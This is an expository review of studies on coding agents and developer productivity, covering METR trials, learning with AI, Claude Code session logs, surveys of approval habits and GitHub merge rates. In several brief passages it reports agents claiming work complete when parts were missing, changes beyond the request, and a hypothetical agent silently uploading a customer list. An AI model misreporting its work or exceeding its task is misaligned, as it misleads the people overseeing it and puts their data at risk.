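METR started a second trial in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with the trial, which covered 57 developers, 143 codebases and over 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

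| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR itself reports the second row as "a speedup of -18%", which looks like a slowdown. In fact the minus sign refers to time. Both trials estimate the percentage change in how long a task takes:

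$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

*E* stands for the expected, or average, value. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 82 minutes with it, *S* is 0.82 − 1, or −18%. A positive *S* means AI made the work slower. The second trial moved the estimate for the original group by 37 percentage points, to −18%. The review *Vibe Coding* says the estimate was "essentially unchanged", apparently because it treats −18% as another slowdown of nearly the same size.

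Percentages of time also differ from percentages of speed. Someone who needs 18% less time per task finishes about 22% more tasks in the same hours, because 1 divided by 0.82 is about 1.22.

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so these figures alone do not rule out that AI still slowed the developers down a little. Researchers in the first trial thought AI might help more on small new projects, but the newcomers, whose projects included more of these, gained less than the returning developers. The intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance. It could also come from how developers and tasks dropped out of the late-2025 trial.

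### How reluctance to work without AI distorted the result

Random assignment makes a fair comparison only among the developers and tasks that enter the experiment. By late 2025, many of the developers and tasks that AI would probably have helped most never entered it.

Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If the people who depend most on AI also gain most from it, their absence makes the average gain look smaller than it is.

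Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Suppose the shop's developer has one such issue and four ordinary ones that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 with AI. All five take 40 hours by hand and 20 with AI, so AI saves half the time. Without the 20-hour issue, the other four take 20 hours by hand and 18 with AI, and the measured saving is only 10%. Random assignment can't correct this because it happens after developers have chosen which tasks to submit.

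Developers were also less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were going especially slowly, leaving them out made work without AI look faster than it was.

Running several agents at once made the recorded task times unreliable. A developer might start one agent on the export at nine o'clock, work on invoices with another while waiting, and finish both at noon. Logging three hours for each task would count six hours of work instead of three, hiding the time saved by doing both together and making AI look too slow. Logging only the minutes spent typing instructions would make AI look too fast. METR considers this error less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

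METR concludes that the true gain was probably larger than its estimate, and its conversations with participants support this. The argument relies partly on developers' expectations, which the first trial had shown to be unreliable, although developers are less likely to misjudge the difference between 2 hours and 20 hours than a 20% saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part for reasons unrelated to AI. It calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the gain since early 2025.

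Agents also changed what developers chose to work on. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. With an agent, the shop's developer may spend an hour building an interactive sales chart that would have taken two days by hand. But nobody would have built the chart without AI, and if the owner hardly looks at it, the gain in value is small.

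### A fixed task, with AI for everyone

A study can avoid the refusals by giving every participant AI and randomising which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design from November 2026. All participants worked on the same research-programming task, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model, or training an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time.

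Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times, or 45% less human time. Since every participant had an AI model, nobody had to give up AI, and nobody could withhold a task.

The figure compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also comes from a pilot with a single task. The speed-up may be smaller on less clearly defined work, because a script's running time is easy to measure and gives quick feedback, which suits both agents and the people steering them.

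### What the operator adds

Experiments that compare people working with and without AI measure how much the AI helps. Measuring the operator's contribution requires the same model to attempt the same task with and without someone steering it. These two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose a script takes 60 minutes to run, an agent alone cuts that to 20, and a person working with the agent cuts it to 18. Comparing that person with an unaided colleague might show a large speed-up, even though the operator contributed only two minutes of the improvement.

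Becker and colleagues offer a rough comparison of this kind from early 2025. They found preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own could often write the core of a solution in several of the projects from their first trial. But the agents usually left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Developers in the trial, many of them using the same model, took their pull requests through the projects' normal review. In those projects, much of the operator's contribution was turning code that basically worked into code a maintainer would merge.

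This was not a randomised comparison, and newer agents leave less work unfinished. But the result fits METR's later study, in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

### Why a short task flatters the tool

The early trials of GitHub Copilot show how much the results depend on the task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write an HTTP server (a program that answers requests from web browsers) in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues object that the developers could see the tests their program had to pass, and that the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

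In a task like this, the researchers have already decided what to build and what counts as finished. Participants don't need to know an old codebase, so the advantage that the experienced developers had in METR's first trial disappears. Participants also don't have to wait for a colleague's approval or maintain the program afterwards.

The shop's export took 20 hours without AI, including 10 hours of writing and testing. If AI cut those 10 hours by 55.8% and changed nothing else, the job would take 14.4 hours, or 28% less time. METR's first trial used real tasks and included responding to review, but it too covered mostly short issues and left out non-programming work.

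### Do novices gain more than experts?

Most randomised trials that compare developers by skill used autocomplete or chat tools, and in most of them the less skilled developers gained more. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers. Access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and less experienced developers benefited more. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week trial at ANZ Bank in which about 100 participants solved Python exercises 42.3% faster with Copilot, and those who knew Python least gained the most.

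By contrast, senior developers did better with AI than juniors in a trial at Google, which Borg and colleagues also describe. The trial gave 96 developers a realistic C++ task, and they were 21% faster on average with AI. That speed-up was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for proficiency and familiarity with the task. Experience may matter more on realistic tasks than in exercises, but one trial of this size can't establish that.

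Novices can gain more from AI than experts and still perform worse. Suppose AI cuts a beginner's time on the export from 30 hours to 18 and an expert's from 10 hours to 8. The beginner saves 40% and the expert 20%, but the expert is still more than twice as fast. For an employer choosing an operator, the total hours, and whether the developer notices the leaking download link, matter more than the percentage saved. A count of completed tasks doesn't show whether the developer noticed the leak, and a developer can raise the count by splitting one change into three.

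These trials are also weak evidence of what happens when someone runs an agent for an afternoon. Autocomplete helps beginners with syntax that experts already know, but working with an agent involves more specifying and checking, which beginners may be less able to do. Records of agent sessions show differences between experienced and new users, but those users chose their own tasks, which may explain some of the differences.

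### Learning with an assistant

If checking AI's work takes skill, it matters whether people who work with AI still learn it. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) tested this with 52 software engineers who had to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, which published the study, calls the participants mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

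The engineers had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half could use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

The AI group scored 50% on average and the group without AI scored 67%. The AI group's score was therefore 17 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower, though Anthropic describes it as 17% lower. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which may be how they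 learned to recognise them.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
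| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people who asked AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI and were slightly faster. Those who had AI write everything saved a few more minutes but scored far lower. The groups are tiny (the 86% is the average of two people), and participants chose how to work, so weaker or less interested programmers may have delegated more.

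Results from other trials differ on whether AI helps or harms learning overall. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI did better on a later test, and a smaller gain remained after a week. Students learned about a quarter more in a session with AI than in one without it. Cheating may explain some of the gain, which falls from about 0.25 standard deviations to 0.15 when the researchers exclude students who admitted breaking the rules.

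*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports that people learning Python with an AI assistant scored higher on assignments than those without one. Even participants who adopted its answers by rote generally outscored the group without an assistant, so a good assignment score is weak evidence that someone has learned to program.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares studies of this kind and describes a similar split in several. People who ask for explanations or hints tend to keep what they learn, while people who ask for solutions tend to do worse later without the assistant. In one set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions. People again chose how to use the tool, so this does not prove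 that asking for explanations would help everyone. It does suggest that a junior developer could produce a working export with AI and still be unable to find the leak in the next one.

### Can someone else maintain the code?

Borg and colleagues tested what happens when another developer takes over AI-assisted code, in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. For the shop, this would mean giving half of the developers an export made with AI and the other half one made without, then asking all of them to add a second currency.

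The second group of developers took about as long with either kind of code, and the quality of their work did not differ significantly. The researchers measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to understand. A further statistical analysis suggested that any advantage from AI was at most small and very uncertain. Code from habitual AI users might have scored slightly higher on CodeHealth. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI, but the researchers treat that figure as observational, unlike the randomised comparison in the second phase.

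This result is encouraging for AI-assisted code that a professional has shaped, but it doesn't extend to code that nobody has read. The experiment took place in late 2024, before most developers used agents, and the task was one feature in one application. Borg and colleagues point to two risks for later research: AI may produce far more code than a task needs, and developers may gradually stop understanding their own systems. Neither is likely to show up in a single handover. The developers who took over the code also had to work without AI. Someone taking over the shop's export today could ask an agent to explain it, or have the agent add the second currency without learning how the export works.

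## Session records and surveys: what operators do and whether skill matters

When developers use coding agents at work, the agents log instructions, commands and interruptions. Anthropic and Cursor, which both sell coding agents, have published analyses of these logs. The analyses show what operators do in far more detail than any trial, but they are weaker evidence on whether skilled operators get better results.

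### How long an agent runs before a person steps in

A session with an interactive agent consists of turns. Each turn starts when the operator writes a prompt and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed for months. Only the longest turns grew. The length exceeded by one turn in a thousand rose from nearly 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the fall: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which made sessions more varied, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks.

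Turn length grew steadily and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that operators were giving agents less freedom than the models could already handle. But turn length is a rough measure of freedom, since a better model may finish the same work sooner.

A typical session has about four turns. Anthropic's later session study found that each prompt led to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a test. For the shop's export, the developer might ask for the feature, answer a question about cancelled orders, point out that tax needs its own column, and ask for a commit. Most steering probably happens between turns like this, without the developer stopping the agent mid-turn.

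For the autonomy study, Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their causes. The most common were these:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
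| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many interruptions therefore don't mean that the agent made a mistake. Claude also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Someone has to be able to answer the agent's questions. If it asks whether three employees who share an account should get the same file, the shop's owner can answer, but a hired programmer would have to find out.

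People steer autonomous agents too. Cursor's *Insights Lab* reports that in June 2026, about a third of single-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more turns. Maintainers merged 67% of the pull requests from the single-turn conversations and 59% of those from the longer ones. This means about 22 of every 100 single-turn conversations led to a merged change, compared with at least 47 of every 100 longer ones. These figures don't prove that more steering would have rescued the failures, because many single-turn conversations may have been questions that needed no code, and people tend to keep talking to an agent when the work looks promising.

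### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default. Users could switch to automatic approval, and those with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. At four turns per session, if interruptions fall at random, roughly 19% of the newcomers' sessions and 31% of the more experienced users' sessions would include at least one.

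Experienced users trust the agent more but also interrupt it more, which Anthropic attributes to a difference in how they supervise it. Suppose the agent building the export starts to rewrite the shop's invoice code. A newcomer who approves every step sees a request to edit the invoice file and refuses. This doesn't count as an interruption, because the agent was already waiting for approval. An experienced user who has let the agent run notices the edit as it happens and presses the stop key, which does count.

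Other explanations are less flattering to operators. Longer turns give them more chances to interrupt, and a per-turn rate doesn't adjust for length. Operators who reach 750 sessions are the ones who stayed, and they may have worked this way from the start. Even operators who interrupt 9% of turns let the other 91% run to the end, and the logs don't show whether they were watching closely or were away.

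Newer figures suggest that people pay much more attention to plans than to individual actions. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Anthropic, which argues in the article for replacing the requests, takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. But a careful reader would also approve most requests, since most commands are harmless. Plans contain more to disagree with. If the agent proposes to email a spreadsheet instead of offering a download, the user is likely to have a preference, and can change the plan without having to redo any code.

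Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in a mode where an AI classifier, rather than the operator, checks each action. Later logs will therefore contain fewer human approvals, even if operators are as careful as before.

Survey evidence also suggests that users approve agents' actions inattentively. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code may not reveal what an agent did. For example, an agent testing an export feature could upload a customer list to an outside service without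 leaving any trace in the pull request.

Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions unread more often. That fits poorly with Anthropic's description of experienced users, who stop checking each small step but still monitor the work as a whole, although Wu and colleagues measured how much autonomy people grant and Anthropic measured how long they had used the tool. Respondents who knew about the risks were no more cautious. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something unread, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

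### Does expertise make an agent more useful?

Anthropic's session study rates how well the operator knows the task. This differs from counting sessions, which measures practice with the tool, something a person who can't program may have plenty of. A model reads the transcript and places the operator on a five-point scale from novice to expert, considering how precisely they give directions, what they ask Claude to verify, and whether they correct Claude more often than Claude corrects them. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

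The study also uses a strict measure called "verified success". A session counts only if the model judges that the person achieved what they set out to do and the transcript contains firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the person's own confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the person's broad occupation group.

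| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

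Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels. An operator seems to need a working knowledge of the subject, and mastery adds only a little.

Experts also got more work out of each prompt. A typical novice's prompt set off about 5 actions and a typical expert's about 12, or 140% more. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work and the people doing it. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions, or 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert.

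Even after this adjustment, the success rates have a weakness, because expertise and success are rated from the same transcript. Suppose two people get equally good exports, but only one asks Claude to test the file with a comma in a product name. That person looks more expert, and the passing test provides the firm evidence required for verified success. Part of the gap between 15% and 28–33% may therefore reflect better evidence of success rather than more frequent success. The gap in partial success, which doesn't require such evidence, is proportionally smaller but still exists.

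Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied users of Cursor in 2025, measuring experience as time spent in work. According to Plushcap's summary of the study, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, acceptance of agent-written code rose by 6% for every standard deviation of experience. If developers with average experience accept 50 of every 100 changes, those one standard deviation above them accept about 53. In most randomised trials of autocomplete and chat tools, by contrast, the less skilled gained more.

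Planning may explain part of it. LeadDev reports that nearly two-thirds of first messages to the agent simply asked it to implement something. More experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan first, and people who planned first accepted more of the resulting code. But the difference in planning was small. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that each standard deviation of experience raised the chance of a planning message by 1.6 percentage points.

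Acceptance is also an ambiguous measure. Senior developers may accept more because they describe the task better, recognise sound code faster, or give agents the jobs they expect to go well. They could also be less fussy, although that seems unlikely for people who know the problems bad code causes later. Sarkar's result makes it plausible that experience helps more with agents than it did with autocomplete, but it can't show that a year of experience would improve anybody's results.

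### People whose job is not programming

Anthropic's session study comes closest to testing whether someone like the shop's owner could do without a developer. A model inferred each user's occupation from file names, documents and vocabulary, which worked for about 70% of sessions. The model had instructions not to treat coding itself as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who writes a script to find missing clauses in contracts still counts as a lawyer.

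In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Counting partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupation groups all came within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better. Anthropic suggests that managing people may be good practice for directing an agent. It also suggests that managers may be quicker to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted, which the measure counts as evidence of success.

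These numbers are remarkable if you assume that programs need programmers, but they have three limitations. A person's occupation doesn't show whether they can program, and many scientists and analysts have programmed for years. People outside software may also ask for simpler programs. Finally, a session counts as a success if people achieved what they set out to do. If the owner asks for an export, opens the file, finds that the totals match and thanks the agent, the session is a verified success. It would still count as one even if the link gave any customer a stranger's orders, because the owner never set out to prevent that.

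The records give some idea of where people without the right knowledge get stuck. In sessions with errors, failed tests or repeated attempts, novices gave up without any code about three times as often as other users. Suppose the export fails because the shop never stored the tax rate at the time of sale. The owner can paste the error message back to the agent, which may work around the problem by applying today's rate to old orders. Someone who knows the books would tell the agent that the invoices show the tax actually charged. Saying so takes no programming skill, but it does take knowledge of the shop that a new programmer wouldn't have.

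Checking is harder for a beginner when nothing visibly fails. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, a position paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), cites research in which experienced developers inspected the details of the code, while novices relied on plain-language explanations and visible results. It also cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing agents' output. If an agent wrote faulty code because it misunderstood something, its plain-language explanation may well repeat the misunderstanding.

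### A weak instruction and a strong one

Much of an operator's skill goes into the first message. A weak instruction for the shop's export might be:

> Let customers download their orders.

A current agent would probably produce something usable from this. It would also have to guess the file format, what to do with cancelled orders, and how much history to include. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral", in which an agent starts building on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and adds a requirement, and the next version contains a new misunderstanding. A stronger instruction settles more in advance:

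> Business customers need their past orders as a spreadsheet for their tax returns. Add a download button to the account page. Include every order and mark cancelled ones. Give tax its own column, and take the amount from the stored invoice, not from today's rate. Don't change the checkout or the invoices, and don't add new libraries. Start with `orders/history.py`, which already fetches a customer's orders. For our test customer, the tax for March must add up to 214.08, as in our books. Test a product name with a comma, a gift message that starts with an equals sign, and a customer with 40,000 orders. Also test that the shop refuses when a logged-in customer requests another customer's file. Show me a plan before you write any code, and ask about anything unclear.

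| Part of the instruction | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|
| The goal (tax returns for business customers) | The customers |
| The contents (cancelled orders, tax, full history) | Bookkeeping and the shop's habits |
| Limits on what may change | The business for the checkout, programming for the libraries |
| The relevant file | This codebase |
| A total that must match | The books |
| Commas, equals signs and 40,000 orders | How spreadsheets and large files go wrong |
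| The request for another customer's file | That links can leak data |
| The plan and the questions | Nothing beyond the habit of asking |

Only the libraries and the file name in the instruction require a programmer, and they are the easiest parts to leave out. An agent can usually find the right file by searching, but it can't learn from the code why customers want the spreadsheet. The test with a second customer is the most valuable line. Anyone can run it, but someone without software experience would be unlikely to think of it.

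The stated reason also helps, because an agent told that the file is for a tax return has reason to ask whether customers need a separate file for each year. The total from the shop's own accounts matters because it is independent evidence, while the agent writes its own tests. If the agent has misunderstood what tax to include, its code and its test will probably contain the same mistake, and the test will pass. Wang and colleagues make the general point that tests are no longer independent evidence when AI produces both the tests and the code.

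A long instruction isn't always worth writing. If the developer only wants to change the colour of the button, explaining the purpose of the account page would take longer than the change. Some requirements become clear only when a person sees a first version, which is a good reason to ask for a plan or a rough draft instead of trying to foresee everything. In the logs, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. A better first message would have prevented some of these, but it's unclear how many, because the logs don't include repeat attempts at the same task with a better prompt.

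### What developers hand over and what they keep

Logs also omit work that people never gave to an agent, so researchers have to ask people what they keep for themselves. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which used the transcripts of seven METR staff members, lists this omission among the reasons its estimate probably overstates the total benefit of AI.

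Respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey did a task themselves instead of giving it to an agent when that would be faster or easier (59%), when they wanted to understand the problem or practise a skill (51%), or when correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task (38%). More respondents reported giving agents high autonomy in testing (53%) and documentation (51%) than in security work (39%) and planning (34%).

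Autonomy varied widely around these averages within every activity. Wu and colleagues attributed 27.6% of the variation to differences between developers and 2.1% to differences between activities, while neither explained the rest. Who is running an agent is therefore a better guide to how much freedom it has than whether it is writing tests or planning. A firm that allows agents to write tests unattended but not to plan may find that its staff give them quite different amounts of freedom on the same activity.

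Respondents mostly stepped in to keep the agent on the task. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misread the task or was going in the wrong direction (65%), that its approach was mistaken or needlessly complicated (54%), and that its changes went beyond the request (51%). Fewer mentioned a risky or destructive command (34%). When asked where an agent should stop and check with them, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

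Agents reduced the workload of 83% of respondents, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Understanding and reviewing code they had not written was rated the most demanding, and 41% said agents often reported a job as complete when parts were missing or broken. For many respondents, reliability alone was not enough reason to give agents more freedom. More than half of the answers included a request for agents whose actions have limits, can be observed or can be undone.

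Before surveying a broader group, Ververs and colleagues studied how four well-known developers who adopted agents early divided work with them. They analysed the 2025 writings of Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison, along with one recorded coding session. The developers delegated much of the implementation, but each settled the purpose, constraints and criteria for success before delegating anything. They also kept control of the architecture. Agents could draft a specification or suggest alternatives, but the developers made the decisions. The developers also chose what information to give the agent and how to phrase the task almost entirely themselves.

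Most of this evidence predates the November 2025 release of Claude Opus 4.5, which Ververs and colleagues treat as a turning point in reliability. They found that agents were much more involved overall by 2026, although developers still reserved some steps for people and remained responsible for the result. The four are also an unusual group, chosen for their records as engineers. Their habits show how highly skilled people used agents well, but don't establish that this level of skill is necessary.

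In an August 2025 survey, more than half of the Anthropic engineers and researchers who answered said they could fully delegate only 0–20% of their work to Claude, which is less than the company's share of AI-written code might suggest. That figure is old for this field, and Anthropic's session records only partly update it. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session inside the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Despite the large drop in interventions, an average of 3.3 per session is still some way from full delegation.

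### How much the answers depend on the question

The largest surveys come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In 2025, about 31% of developers used agents at least once a month, according to Tech Brew (2025), and the share who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools had risen from 31% to 46% in a year. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 1,100 people that April, in which agent use had risen to 59% and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. But 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

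Some of the rise may come from differences in who answered the two surveys, so the size of the change is uncertain, though there is little doubt about its direction. The share of people who used neither agents nor any other AI tool also went up, from 14% to 21%, which would be surprising if both surveys had reached similar people.

The full 2026 survey had over 30,000 respondents. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, among developers who use AI, 67% used it to write code in areas they already knew and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. For the shop, that would mean AI helps build the export, but a person still deals with the wholesale customer who slows down the checkout at noon.

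Anthropic's session logs suggest a faster shift. The share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software rose from 14% in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The logs are compatible with the survey because they count sessions rather than people. A few heavy users who deploy something every hour would raise the share of sessions without affecting the survey. Similarly, most people could avoid running agents unsupervised even though a quarter of Claude Code sessions start without permission requests.

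Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents have some level of trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. Much of that increase probably comes from the answer options. The 87% includes 48% who trust AI when they can easily verify the output and 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. Someone with either view might well have reported distrust when asked about accuracy in 2025. Only 7% trust AI for many tasks including important decisions, and that figure is better evidence of the need for an operator than the 87%. For the 48%, it matters what each person can verify. The shop's owner can easily verify a total and may believe that this covers the whole export.

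Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) lists further reasons for caution with these surveys. People choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's website, blog or email list. In 2026 the survey also changed its question about AI use and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of the 583 responses they received, after removing duplicates, failed attention checks and 251 responses completed implausibly fast.

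Even honest answers from a representative sample have limits. A developer who says that an agent can't take over a task may never have tried it with the current model. One person may count a job that needs two minutes of checking as "fully delegated", while another may not. The developers in METR's first trial worked more slowly with AI but believed they had worked faster, even though they were describing tasks they had finished themselves. Operators can probably report what they prefer to keep and what annoys them, but finding out whether their steering improved the code requires examining the code, since they may not know about the faults they missed.

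## Public repositories: who checks and merges AI-written changes

Public repositories record what happened to code after an AI agent finished writing it. On GitHub, the most widely used host for such projects, anyone can see who opened a pull request, who commented on it and which account merged it. Researchers first have to identify the agents' pull requests, and many agents are hard to spot.

### Recognising an agent's work

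Most coding agents leave traces. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, used them to estimate that 16–23% of 129,134 GitHub projects had adopted an agent by the end of October 2025. Researchers look mainly for these:

- a co-author line in a commit, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude"
- a branch name with a standard beginning, such as `codex/` or `copilot/`
- a bot account that opens the pull request, as the agent Devin has
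- a file of instructions for the agent, such as `CLAUDE.md`, which shows that somebody set up an agent but not which changes it wrote

Users can switch off the co-author line and change the branch name. If the shop's developer did both and opened the export's pull request under their own name, a researcher would count the export as human-written.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and attributed 850,157 commits to Claude Code by combining several methods. Searching only for its bot account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The results also depend on whether researchers search commits or pull requests. Codex is the largest agent by pull requests but hardly appears in commits, while the opposite is true of Claude Code. Counting pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters found by searching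 commits.

Published totals of AI-written pull requests are therefore minimums, and the pull requests that studies label as human include some that AI wrote. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, calls pull requests in the second group "unmarked" instead of human-written, because the startup's engineers used agents too. This mixing probably makes AI-written and human-written changes look more alike than they are.

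### Merge rates by agent and task

Much of the research on merging uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from five AI agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) describes its most-used part, which covers 33,596 pull requests up to August 1, 2025, from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Projects had merged 71.5% of these pull requests and closed 21.6% without merging, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026). The rest were still open.

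*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, July 2026) builds on AIDev with later data. It covers 9,428 closed pull requests by agents from 489 Python projects, up to November 2025. Because some projects merge nearly everything and others are strict, it also estimates each agent's merge rate after adjusting for the project and for how long the project had been using agents. The first column of the table comes from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026).

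| Agent | AIDev, all pull requests | Python projects, closed pull requests | Python projects, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 37.8% | 43.0% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 69.4% | 59.6% |

The adjustment moves Claude Code ahead of Codex, although the difference between them could be due to chance and Claude Code's figure is based on only 219 pull requests. Codex evidently did much of its work in projects that merge pull requests readily. Copilot had unusually many open pull requests, and leaving them out probably explains part of its rise from 43.0% to 69.4%.

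The tools differ in what they make public, so none of these columns is a good guide to which agent writes the best code. Copilot's agent works in a draft pull request, so an attempt that the operator abandons still appears on GitHub as an unmerged pull request. An operator who discards a bad result from an interactive Claude Code session never opens a pull request for it.

The unadjusted merge rate for pull requests labelled as human in the Python projects was about 85%. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares closed pull requests in AIDev and finds that 76.8% of those by agents and 82.8% of those by people were merged. This six-point gap is small compared with the gaps between agents.

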